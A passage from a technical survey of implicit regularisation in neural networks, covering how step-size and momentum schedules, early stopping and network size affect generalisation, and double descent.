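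Gradient matching could test the link in deep networks, but Rudoler and colleagues have so far applied it to early stopping only in linear regression. Their dropout experiments are a reason for caution. Theory for linear models also relates dropout to an L2 penalty, but in deep networks trained on handwritten digits, the best-fitting L2 penalty explained only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. Retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

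## Step-size and momentum schedules

Effective time measures how far training has run, and each step adds an amount that depends on the step size and momentum. A step-size or momentum schedule can therefore limit training much as early stopping does, without a validation set. Schedules also control the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and in nonlinear networks they can change which solution training finds.

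### Effective time

Momentum enlarges the step size $\eta$ to an effective step of $\eta/(1-m)$. (It is a different quantity from the effective step size of a normalised layer, which depends on the length of the weights.) Adding up the effective steps gives the effective time,

$$T = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{1-m_k}.$$

Raising the momentum from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the effective step five times as large.

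A falling step size can put a ceiling on $T$. If it shrinks by a factor $r$ every epoch, the momentum is constant and an epoch has $b$ mini-batches, the sum is a geometric series and can never exceed

$$\frac{b\,\eta_0}{(1-m)(1-r)}.$$

If the step size is multiplied by $r = 0.99$ after each epoch, the sum of the step sizes can't exceed that of 100 epochs at the initial step size. If the step size instead falls like $1/k$, the sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

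Wu and colleagues proved error bounds for linear regression trained by a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over $n$ examples, with a step size that starts at $\eta$ and halves after every $N = n/\log n$ examples. The effective time, which is the sum of the step sizes, is then below $2\eta N$. For a million examples, that is about 14 per cent of what a constant step size of $\eta$ would give. In the bounds, $1/(\eta N)$ plays the role of the ridge coefficient $\lambda$ and separates the directions that training fits from those it mostly does not.

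The other effect of a falling step size is to suppress gradient noise. Suppose the noise along a direction of curvature $s$ has variance $\nu^2$. For small steps, the weights end up jittering around the minimum with a variance of about

$$\frac{\eta}{1-m}\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{2s},$$

which adds about $\frac{\eta}{1-m}\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{4}$ to the training loss. Cutting the step size by a factor of ten removes nine-tenths of this extra loss. That is why the loss often drops sharply just after a cut, even though the cut slows progress along flat directions.

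### A published schedule worked through

In their 2014 experiments on network size, Neyshabur and colleagues started the step size at 0.1 and reduced it by 1 per cent after each epoch. They started momentum at 0.5 and raised it by 0.02 per epoch until it reached 0.9. With 50,000 images of handwritten digits in mini-batches of 100, each epoch had 500 steps.

| Epochs completed | Step size | Momentum | Effective step | Effective time so far |
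|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 3,400 |
| 50 | 0.061 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14,000 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 26,000 |
| 200 | 0.013 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 37,600 |
| 300 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 41,800 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 44,300 |

The step size only falls, but the effective step quadruples over the first 20 epochs before it starts to shrink. The two schedules together therefore act as a warm-up followed by a decay. The warm-up mainly keeps the early steps small. It hardly affects the total, since a momentum of 0.9 from the start would have raised the ceiling on that total only to 50,000.

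An effective time of 44,300 corresponds to a ridge coefficient of about 0.00002 under the rule $\lambda = 1/t$, which is weak regularisation. The common weight decay of 0.0005 corresponds to an effective time of 2,000, which the schedule passes in its fifteenth epoch. In a linear model, the ceiling on effective time would matter only for very flat directions. Along a direction of curvature 0.00001, training would recover at most 36 per cent of the solution, however many epochs it ran.

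This analysis is a heuristic. For a quadratic loss, the sum describes progress well only where $\eta s$ is below $(1-\sqrt{m})^2$, which at epoch 20 means a curvature below about 0.03. Along steeper directions the weights overshoot and oscillate but settle within a few hundred steps, so the ceiling is irrelevant there. A more serious problem is that a network's curvature changes as it trains, so no fixed set of directions stays out of reach. The larger networks in the 2014 experiments reached zero training error under this schedule despite the ceiling.

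### Momentum compared with ridge regression

Early-stopped gradient descent has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, derived a similar result for momentum in least squares. In the limit of small steps, the weights move like a ball rolling with friction:

$$w'' + \mu\,w' = -\nabla L(w), \qquad \mu = \frac{1-m}{\sqrt{\eta}}.$$

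Time now runs as $t = k\sqrt{\eta}$ after $k$ steps. A ball released from rest under a constant force covers a distance proportional to $t^2$, so early in training the fraction recovered along a direction of curvature $s$ is about $st^2/2$. Ridge regression recovers about $s/\lambda$ along a flat direction. The two agree at

$$t = \sqrt{2/\lambda}.$$

With this matching, they bound the risk at 1.54 times that of ridge regression. For an isotropic signal (the Bayes setting), they found that the best stopping time gives a risk between 1 and 1.035 times that of the best ridge regression. The table compares their bounds with the ratios they measured on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 500 weights.

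| Risk relative to ridge | Momentum | Plain gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, matched settings | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| Largest measured ratio, matched settings | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Bound, both tuned optimally (Bayes) | 1.035 | 1.22 |
| Measured, both tuned optimally (Bayes) | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Momentum looks like a closer substitute for ridge than plain gradient descent is, but in their experiments Wang, Zhou and Fu gave each direction its own friction. They set it just above $2\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the direction's curvature, because at that value the weights approach the minimum fastest without overshooting. Ordinary momentum uses the same friction for all weights, which makes a great difference along flat directions. When $s = 0.001$ and $t = 100$, the matching $\lambda$ is 0.0002. Ridge then recovers 83 per cent of the solution, and momentum with friction set for that direction recovers 82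 per cent. With a common friction of 2, which suits a direction of curvature 1, momentum recovers only 5 per cent. Its squared bias is then more than 30 times that of ridge, so the 1.54 bound cannot hold for momentum as people normally use it.

The older rule, $\lambda = 1/T$, still works in this example. The effective time is $T = t/\mu = 50$, and ridge with $\lambda = 1/50$ also recovers 5 per cent. The rule therefore remains the right match for linear regression with a fixed momentum. Being close to ridge helps only when ridge suits the problem, and ridge does not suit problems where the signal lies mostly in steep directions.

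### Large initial step sizes

In linear regression, a schedule changes how far training gets along a fixed path, or how noisy the path is. In a deep network it can also lead to a different solution. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with initial step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01. The smaller step size gave better training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when the schedule first cut the step size. After that cut, the run that started at 0.1 generalised better.

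They explain this by the order in which a network learns different patterns. An example is a dataset with two kinds of pattern. The first is noisy, and a linear classifier can fit it, but generalising takes many examples. The second takes only a few distinct forms, so a handful of examples is enough, but fitting it requires a nonlinear network. A fifth of the examples contain only the first pattern, a fifth contain only the second, and the rest contain both.

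With a large step size, gradient noise keeps disturbing the hidden units, so the network can't retain the compact pattern. It therefore learns the noisy pattern from all the examples that contain it, which make up 80 per cent of the data, and learns the compact pattern after the step size falls. With a small step size, the network memorises the compact pattern almost at once. Its loss on the examples with both patterns then becomes small and their gradients shrink, so it has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20 per cent of the data that contains only that pattern.

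Li and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer network with artificial Gaussian noise in the gradients. Their lower bound on the small-step network's test error holds for a range of stopping points at low training loss, so stopping at a different point in that range would not bring the error below the bound. The result depends on the loss being non-convex, because a strongly convex loss has a single minimum and the order of learning does not affect the final solution.

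An experiment on real images tested the idea by modifying 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images with a small, easily memorised patch, which replaced the whole photograph in a fifth of those images. A network trained on this dataset with a small step size classified about 70 per cent of clean validation images correctly, compared with about 83 per cent for one trained with a small step size on the unmodified dataset. A network with a large initial step size did not learn to use the patch until the step size fell at epoch 30. These runs show that the mechanism can occur, but the patch was designed to trigger it, and nobody knows how much of an ordinary photograph behaves like the patch.

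Another experiment used ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adding noise before each activation layer, and reducing it later in training, raised the validation accuracy of a network trained with a small step size by 4.72 percentage points. So a large step size helps partly by adding noise, which agrees with D'Angelo and colleagues' account of weight decay in image networks.

### The penalty from finite steps

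Large steps have an effect even without noise. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared one step of full-batch gradient descent with gradient flow over the same time $\eta$. Writing $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, gradient flow moves the weights by

$$-\eta g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 Hg + \dots,$$

because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient step moves them by $-\eta g$ only. The difference is $-\frac{1}{2}\eta^2 Hg$, and since $Hg$ is half the gradient of $\lVert g\rVert^2$, the step follows the flow of a modified loss much more closely:

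$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2.$$

Finite steps thus act like a penalty on steep parts of the loss surface. For a single direction with $\eta s = 0.1$, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.9, compared with 0.905 for gradient flow on the original loss and 0.9003 for gradient flow on the modified loss.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not move the minima of the training loss. It can still affect which minimum training reaches when there are many. One of Barrett and Dherin's examples is the model $f(x) = abx$ fitted to one data point, where every pair with $ab = y/x$ fits perfectly. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. A gradient step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2 r^2x^2$, where $r$ is the current residual, so moderate steps bring $a$ and $b$ closer in size and lead to smaller weights. Starting from $a =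 2$, $b = 0$ with $x = y = 1$, gradient flow ends with $a^2+b^2 = 4.47$, while gradient descent with step size 0.2 ends with 4.32.

To test whether penalising the squared gradient affects generalisation, Barrett and Dherin added it to the loss as an explicit term with its own coefficient. They report a small gain in the test accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than the correlation between step size and accuracy, because changing the step size also changes the speed of training and, with mini-batches, the noise in the updates.

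Rudoler and colleagues rechecked the coefficient in 2026 with their gradient-matching method. They trained networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits, using widths from 50 to 1,600 and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5, and compared single gradient steps with an accurate numerical solution of the gradient flow. The method recovered the predicted coefficient, as expected for small steps, because the coefficient follows from a Taylor expansion. Larger coefficients again went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, but the researchers describe the experiment as a calibration check on their method, not as proof that the penalty explains test accuracy.

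(Both papers write the coefficient as $\eta p/4$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, which seems to imply that larger networks get a stronger penalty. It multiplies the squared gradient averaged over the parameters, however, so $p$ cancels.)

### How much fixed momentum adds

If momentum only enlarges the effective step, training without momentum should work just as well with a larger step size. In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) proved that it nearly does when steps are small and gradient noise is the main source of instability.

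Their simplest example also shows that momentum does not help by averaging out noise. Suppose every gradient is the same constant plus independent noise. At the same effective step size, momentum of 0.9 reduces the variance of a single update by a factor of 19. But successive updates then share much of their noise, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. Momentum makes the path smoother, but after 1,000 steps the weights end in almost the same place, and the variance of their position is less than 1 per cent lower than without momentum.

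Under the general theorem, the two methods produce nearly the same distribution of outcomes over about $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is now the effective step size. Over a longer period, of order $1/\eta^2$ steps, an overparameterised network can reach a connected set of minima and drift slowly along it. Wang and colleagues proved that this drift has the same limit with and without momentum. Stochastic gradient descent may favour some solutions over others partly through this drift, so momentum should not change that effect either.

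Momentum also made little difference in practice when step sizes were modest. On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network trained with batches of 1,024 did about as well without momentum as with it, once the step size was increased to match. When the language model RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on five tasks, accuracies with and without momentum were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and neither method was consistently ahead.

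Momentum did help with larger batches, where the best step size is larger, because it keeps training stable at larger steps. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent diverges if $\eta s$ exceeds 2, but with momentum the limit is $2(1+m)$. At $m = 0.9$, the largest stable effective step is 19 times that of plain descent. To separate the effects of curvature and noise, Wang and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with smaller, more numerous steps, amplifying the gradient noise to keep its total effect the same. The advantage of momentum shrank with the step size until it was no longer visible.

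The schedule of the effective step matters more than the combination of $\eta$ and $m$ that produces it, at least while steps are small. The theorem also allows momentum to change during training, but it no longer holds if $1-m$ becomes as small as the effective step.

### Stopping part-way through a schedule

When the step size decays during training, the checkpoints compared in early stopping differ in step size as well as training time, and so in how much noise is left in the weights. Early stopping does not separate the effect of longer training from the effect of a smaller step size.

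Suppose a run planned for 100,000 steps lowers the step size along a cosine curve from its peak to a tenth of the peak. If it is stopped at step 50,000, its step size is still 55 per cent of the peak. A run planned for 50,000 steps has finished its decay by then, so its step size is 5.5 times smaller, and the extra loss from noise is smaller by roughly the same factor. But the stopped run has covered 52 per cent more effective time. A lower validation error in the shorter run may only mean that its weights have settled, and is not evidence that the longer run was overtraining.

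In the CIFAR-10 runs of Li and colleagues, anyone who compared the two step sizes before epoch 60 would have chosen the smaller one, which turned out worse. In the large-step run, accuracy levelled off before the step-size cut and jumped after it. A patience rule could easily have stopped training on that plateau. The patience should therefore be longer than any phase of constant step size, and comparisons between run lengths should use runs that have completed their step-size decay. Early stopping then loses one of its main advantages over weight decay, because a single run no longer provides every candidate stopping point.

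Warmup-stable-decay schedules recover part of this advantage. The step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls to near zero in a short final phase. A checkpoint from the constant phase does not depend on the planned length of the run, so the final phase can start from any such checkpoint. Comparing stopping points at 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, each followed by a decay of 10,000 steps, takes 140,000 steps, against 290,000 for four separate runs. The validation error has to be measured at the end of each decay, because during the constant phase it still includes the noise.

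Schedule-free training removes the decay altogether. It keeps the step size constant after any warm-up, maintains a running average of the weights, and uses that average as the model. Averaging cancels much of the jitter, so every checkpoint is a finished model and ordinary early stopping applies again. The average also includes early weights, which is itself a form of regularisation. For a plain average over a gradient-flow path from zero, the fraction recovered is

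$$1 - \frac{1-e^{-st}}{st},$$

or about $st/2$ along a flat direction, so the average at time $t$ resembles ridge regression with $\lambda = 2/t$. Schedule-free methods compute their gradients at a point between the current weights and the average, so this formula is only a rough guide to them.

### Momentum that rises during training

Fixed momentum has a fixed memory, about ten steps for $m = 0.9$. If momentum rises as

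$$m_k = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta + k},$$

the memory grows in proportion to the length of the run so far. Under a constant gradient, the distance covered after $k$ steps is then about $\eta k^2/(2(1+\delta))$, compared with $\eta k/(1-m)$ for fixed momentum. With $\delta = 8$, that is more than 50 times as far after 10,000 steps. Here $1-m$ does become as small as the effective step in the theorem of Wang, Malladi and colleagues, so their finding that momentum adds little does not apply.

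Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, analysed how momentum schedules affect the loss in a linear model whose curvatures and signal follow power laws. They showed that fixed momentum only rescales time, by the same factor as the effective step, so the loss falls with the same exponent. With rising momentum, effective time grows faster than the number of steps $k$, which improves the exponent over a wide range of problems. Pure $k^2$ growth is unstable with noisy gradients, so their method, DANA, also shrinks the contribution of momentum over time. In one typical case, effective time then grows like $k^{1.5}$. DANA also improved the exponents for small language models (LSTMs, an older type of network for text). Schedule-free SGD, at one end of the same family, only matched plain SGD.

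*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) combined the idea with AdamW for large language models. Because Adam averages past gradients, raising its momentum extends the average further back without enlarging the step. The paper's optimiser, ADANA, therefore multiplies the average by a slowly growing factor, $(1+k)^{0.15}$ in the best version, and adds the current gradient for stability. On models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, a tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage persisted as the models grew. ADANA also lets weight decay fall like $1/k$. In some optimisers, that change alone improved compute efficiency by about 10 per cent.

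AdEMAMix, which appeared in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, takes a simpler route. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that a single average with a long memory reacts too slowly to recent gradients, so the method keeps a fast average $\hat g_t$ and adds a very slow one, $\bar g_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat g_t + \alpha\,\bar g_t}{\sqrt{\hat r_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The slow average in AdEMAMix typically has a memory of 10,000 steps. With $\alpha = 5$, a gradient component that persists that long moves the weights about six times as far as it would under the fast average alone. Both $\alpha$ and the slow memory increase gradually from the start of training, and *Connections between Schedule-Free Optimizers, AdEMAMix, and Accelerated SGD Variants* (2025) usually spreads this increase over the whole run. AdEMAMix still beat AdamW after the step size had decayed, so its advantage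 is more than a temporary reduction in noise. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it was one of the two most consistent improvements on AdamW, particularly in longer runs.

These gains are in speed. Ferbach and colleagues' theory assumes that every example is new and that labels contain no noise, so there is nothing to overfit. The ADANA experiments also drew fresh text at every step. A lower loss after the same amount of computation therefore shows that the optimiser made more progress, but not whether it would find a solution that generalises better from a fixed dataset. On repeated data, covering more effective time per step should also cause overtraining sooner, which would make the choice of stopping point more important.

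The speed gains may also depend on the task. AlgoPerf is a benchmark that scores optimisers on how quickly they reach a target performance on a range of tasks. In its October 2026 results, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), an AdEMAMix entry came second with a score of 0.52. But its warm-up was set to 500,000 steps, far longer than any of the runs, so the entry never used the slow average and behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry, which did use the slow average, spread the warm-up over 60 per cent of each task's step budget and came twelfth with 0.25. The benchmark's analysis attributes the lower score to settings that transfer poorly between tasks, so the results don't show how AdEMAMix would rank if it were tuned for each task separately.

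## What happens as the network grows

In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues found that test error kept falling as a network gained hidden units, rather than falling and then rising as classically expected. Researchers later found a peak in test error at intermediate sizes and showed that early stopping or well-tuned weight decay can remove it.

### The 2014 experiments

Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They reduced every image to 100 pixels, trained on 50,000 digits or 40,000 photographs, and kept another 10,000 images for validation. They used stochastic gradient descent with no weight decay or dropout, under the schedule that keeps effective time below about 44,300. For each number of hidden units, they measured test error at convergence and when validation error was lowest.

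They also modified the cross-entropy loss so that it is exactly zero on an example once the correct class scores at least 13 more than every other class. The unmodified loss keeps falling as the weights grow. With the modified loss, a network with zero loss on all examples is at a global minimum, so larger weights can't reduce the loss further.

On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units, and so $32 \times (100+10) = 3{,}520$ weights, was large enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling in larger networks, although on the classical view it should have started to rise once extra units could no longer reduce the training error. It did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples, which happens at 455 units. The paper plots the two test errors as curves and gives no numbers for the gap between them, but its argument does not depend on that gap, since the larger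 networks did better even when trained to convergence.

A similar experiment in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units on MNIST training sets of several sizes. Test error again kept falling beyond the width at which training error reached zero. However, a run could end as soon as training error was zero, so some of the wide networks may have stopped well before convergence.

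### What the controls rule out

One possible explanation is that 50,000 examples are too many to overfit. Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, averaging over five repetitions. A network with 19 hidden units already has more weights than this smaller MNIST set has examples, yet larger networks still did better.

Larger networks might also approximate the true function better, and this gain could hide an increase in overfitting. To remove the gain, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network, with four hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on all the data, including the test set. They then replaced the labels with its predictions. A network of that size can represent the new labels exactly, so extra units cannot improve the approximation. Test error still fell as the networks grew, even after training error had reached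 zero.

Even with this control, larger networks may be easier to train. A small network may be able to represent the labels even if training cannot find the right weights. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always learn data labelled by a small network. Easier training would explain the fall in training error better than the later fall in test error.

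They also changed 5 per cent of these new labels at random, or about 100 in a set of 2,000. A network with zero training error has memorised all the wrong labels. There was still no significant overfitting, so the result does not require perfectly clean labels, although 5 per cent is a mild test.

Tuned weight decay improved generalisation slightly and left the trend with size unchanged. The gain should have been larger if the large networks had been overfitting badly without a penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues also replaced stochastic gradient descent with batch conjugate gradient, which computes each gradient on the full training set and sets the length of each step automatically. The results were almost identical, so neither mini-batch noise nor the step-size and momentum schedule can be essential, and the ceiling on effective time cannot be the main explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues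 suggested that some other form of implicit regularisation was acting.

### Earlier evidence on conjugate gradient

The conjugate gradient result disagrees with an earlier one. Caruana and colleagues fitted networks to 20 noisy points from a two-part curve, five on a slow wave and 15 on a wave three times as fast. Polynomials could not fit both parts well. A polynomial of order 6 suited the slow part but was too stiff for the fast one, while one of order 10 fitted the fast part better but overfitted the slow one. Networks with up to 100 hidden units, trained by ordinary gradient descent, fitted both parts without significant overfitting. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error but overfitted, mostly in the slow part, and was prone to this even at its best network size.

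The difference may come from how far training went. Caruana and colleagues ran gradient descent for 20,000 steps while lowering the step size linearly from 0.5 to zero, an effective time of 5,000. Conjugate gradient fits flat directions much faster, and its lower training error suggests that it had fitted more of the noise. It also usually produced larger weights. In the 2014 experiments, both algorithms ran until the loss was zero, so neither fitted the training data more closely than the other. The tasks differ too, since a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, whereas a regression model can keep reducing its error until it passes through every noisy point.

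### Large networks with early stopping

Caruana and colleagues also compared network sizes on seven problems. These included pronouncing English text (NETtalk), computing the parity of a string of bits, controlling a robot arm, modelling sonar readings and steering a car from camera images. They kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, to make overfitting possible. The networks had 2 to 800 hidden units, or roughly 500 to 100,000 weights.

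With early stopping, the largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that confirming it statistically took many trials. Using a network slightly too small hurt performance more than using one far too large. Some small networks also overtrained considerably, notably on NETtalk, so choosing a small network does not replace early stopping.

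To find out why size mattered so little, they trained a network with 800 hidden units on NETtalk and, after each epoch, compared its predictions with those of the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units. The large network came closest to the 10-unit network first, then to the 25-unit network, and so on in order of size. At the closest points, the squared difference between its predictions and a smaller network's was about 200 to 400, compared with about 1,600 between any of the networks' predictions and the correct outputs. Early stopping can therefore halt a large network at about the point where it resembles a smaller network of the right size, so the large network need not generalise worse. This doesn't explain why large networks sometimes generalise better.

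In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on a much larger problem by training networks with five hidden layers on 300 hours of telephone conversations. Each network classified short stretches of sound, called frames, and a speech recogniser turned its outputs into words. The table gives their results, with word error rates in per cent.

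| Parameters | Accuracy on held-out frames | Word errors, training data | Word errors, test data | Word errors, test data, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 66% | 17.5 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| 100 million | 79% | 13.7 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| 200 million | 86% | 11.6 | 20.9 | 20.7 |

Stopping the 200-million-parameter network at its best epoch gave a word error rate of 20.7 per cent, half a percentage point lower than the 36-million-parameter network, with more than five times as many parameters. This is a best-case figure, because Maas and colleagues picked the epoch with the lowest error on the test set itself. It is unclear whether the 200-million-parameter network did better than the 100-million-parameter one, which the paper lists at 20.8 per cent in one place and 20.7 in another.

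The largest network did not overfit in the classical sense, since its test error levelled off instead of rising, but its extra capacity brought almost no benefit. The training rule was based on the loss on held-out frames, which kept improving with network size while the word error rate hardly changed. Early stopping can therefore choose the wrong stopping point when the validation set does not measure the error that matters.

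### Why overtraining peaks when parameters equal examples

Advani and Saxe found that overtraining is worst at an intermediate size, when the network has as many parameters as training examples. Their explanation starts from linear regression, where training to convergence on $n$ examples with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2/(ns)$ to the error along a direction of curvature $s$. Directions with $s = 0$ add no noise because the weights never move along them, so the harm comes from directions whose curvature is small but not zero.

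Suppose there are $n$ examples and $p$ weights, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. For large $n$ and $p$, the nonzero curvatures lie between

$$\left(1-\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

The lower limit is zero only when $p = n$. If $p$ is larger than $n$, a fraction $1 - n/p$ of the directions has exactly zero curvature. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. The curvatures of the other directions are separated from zero by a gap that widens as the network grows.

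There is a simple geometric reason for the small curvatures. To fit the noise in one label without disturbing the other predictions, the weights must change along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. The other $n-1$ inputs leave $p-n+1$ dimensions free, so this part has a squared length of about $p-n+1$. When $p = n$, only one dimension is left. The perpendicular part is then short, and it takes a large change in the weights to fit the noise. When $p = 2n$, there is plenty of room and a small change is enough. Adding up the effect of all $n$ labels (for normally distributed inputs) gives an average contribution to test error of

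$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \quad (p > n+1), \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \quad (p < n-1).$$

| Parameters per example | Directions never learned | Smallest nonzero curvature relative to the largest | Fitted noise in the test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0.11 | $0.33\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.5 | none | 0.03 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.9 | none | 0.0007 | $9\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1 | none | 0 | no limit |
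| 2 | 50% | 0.03 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 4 | 75% | 0.11 | $0.33\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | 90% | 0.27 | $0.11\,\sigma^2$ |

The order-20 polynomial that Caruana and colleagues fitted to 21 points is an example of the worst case, since it has exactly 21 coefficients.

The directions that would add the most test error are also the slowest to learn, so early stopping works well here. At time $t$, the noise along any one direction is at most about $0.41\,\sigma^2 t/n$, however small the curvature. The peak in test error is therefore finite at any stopping time and grows as training continues.

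The table leaves out the error that arises when part of the true function lies along directions the network never learns. In a linear model where every new weight also adds to the function to be learned, this error can outweigh the reduction in noise. In a nonlinear network, the function to be learned is fixed, and extra hidden units only add ways to represent it.

### The same peak in nonlinear networks

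To test whether the linear explanation also holds for nonlinear networks, Advani and Saxe generated data from a "teacher" network with 15 inputs and 30 ReLU units, adding as much noise as signal. They trained "student" networks of many sizes on 300 examples. When they trained only the output weights, they averaged the results over 50 random starts.

With the hidden layer fixed at random values, overtraining peaked near 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equalled the number of training examples. When both layers were trained, each hidden unit had 16 weights, and the peak moved to about 19 units, where the two numbers were again equal. Overtraining was also milder, because test error levelled off over time instead of growing without limit.

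The best network size depended on when training stopped. With a fixed hidden layer and early stopping, the best student was the largest, with 16,326 units, or 54 per training example. After very long training, the best student had about 60 units. When both layers were trained, a network with 34,430 units did well with early stopping, but about five units were best without it. So large networks are not always better at convergence, although they were in the 2014 experiments.

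The amount of label noise probably explains much of this difference. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the largest student did best even without early stopping. Handwritten digits have few wrong labels, so the 2014 experiments were closer to this case. Advani and Saxe also trained networks to tell sevens from nines using 1,024 MNIST images. The larger networks did better, and overtraining again did the most harm at intermediate sizes, though the peak was less distinct because training lasted only 5,000 epochs.

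The same analysis explains why standard bounds on generalisation mislead for wide networks. These bounds rely on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a network can fit random labels, which grows with the number of hidden units, so they get worse as the network widens. But if the hidden layer is fixed and the output weights start near zero, gradient descent can change those weights along at most as many directions as there are training examples. Once there are more hidden units than examples, the smallest nonzero curvature of the loss rises with width, which limits how large the weights can grow. A bound that accounts for this limit falls as the network widens further, in line with the simulations.

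### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) combined the classical U-shaped curve and the behaviour of very large models into a single curve, called double descent. As the model grows, test error first falls, then rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training example (the interpolation threshold). Beyond that size it falls again, often below the lowest point of the U.

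Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a network with a fixed random hidden layer, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error and the length of the weight vector both peaked at 10,000 hidden units, where the network was no better than guessing. Test error then fell steeply as the network grew. They argue that a larger model offers more ways to fit the data exactly, including some with smaller weights and smoother functions. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, raising the number of random units from 40 to 4,000 reduced the rescaled length of the weight vector from 695 to 159.

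They found a similar curve when they trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits. With ten output classes, fitting every output exactly means satisfying $4{,}000 \times 10 = 40{,}000$ conditions, so the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. Classifying every digit correctly can take far fewer parameters. The 32-unit network of 2014 correctly classified all 50,000 of its training digits with 3,520 weights. This is one reason the threshold cannot be located from the number of parameters alone.

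Double descent was observed before it was named. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper three decades earlier, and notes that it also appears in linear models. Belkin and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked it partly because they almost always regularised flexible models, which can hide the peak in test error.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that the effect also occurs in modern deep networks. As the measure of complexity, they replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number depends on training time and regularisation strength as well as network size, so a large network can have low effective complexity if its training stops early. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary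 of the same work, notes that the peak appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation.

Even then, the peak often does not appear. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), test error in most cases fell without peaking as networks grew. Variance rose and then fell, but bias fell steadily and was usually larger, so the hump in variance did not show in the total error. Adding label noise enlarged the hump and produced double descent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that label noise makes the peak higher and moves it towards larger networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

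This fits the 2014 results on clean data, where test error kept falling as the networks grew past the size at which they first fitted the training set. It is less clear why 5 per cent label noise produced no visible peak, though the noise may have been too weak.

### Removing the peak with weight decay

Early stopping limits the peak in test error by leaving the directions in which the loss is flattest unfitted, and an L2 penalty has much the same effect. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that the best L2 penalty removes the peak in one family of linear models.

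In their setting, the labels are a linear function of $D$ independent, normally distributed inputs, with a true weight vector $\theta$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A model of size $p$ sees only $p$ random combinations of the inputs and fits a ridge regression to them. The part of the signal that it cannot see acts as extra noise, so the total noise variance is on average

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \Big(1-\frac{p}{D}\Big)\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

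and the best penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{D}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

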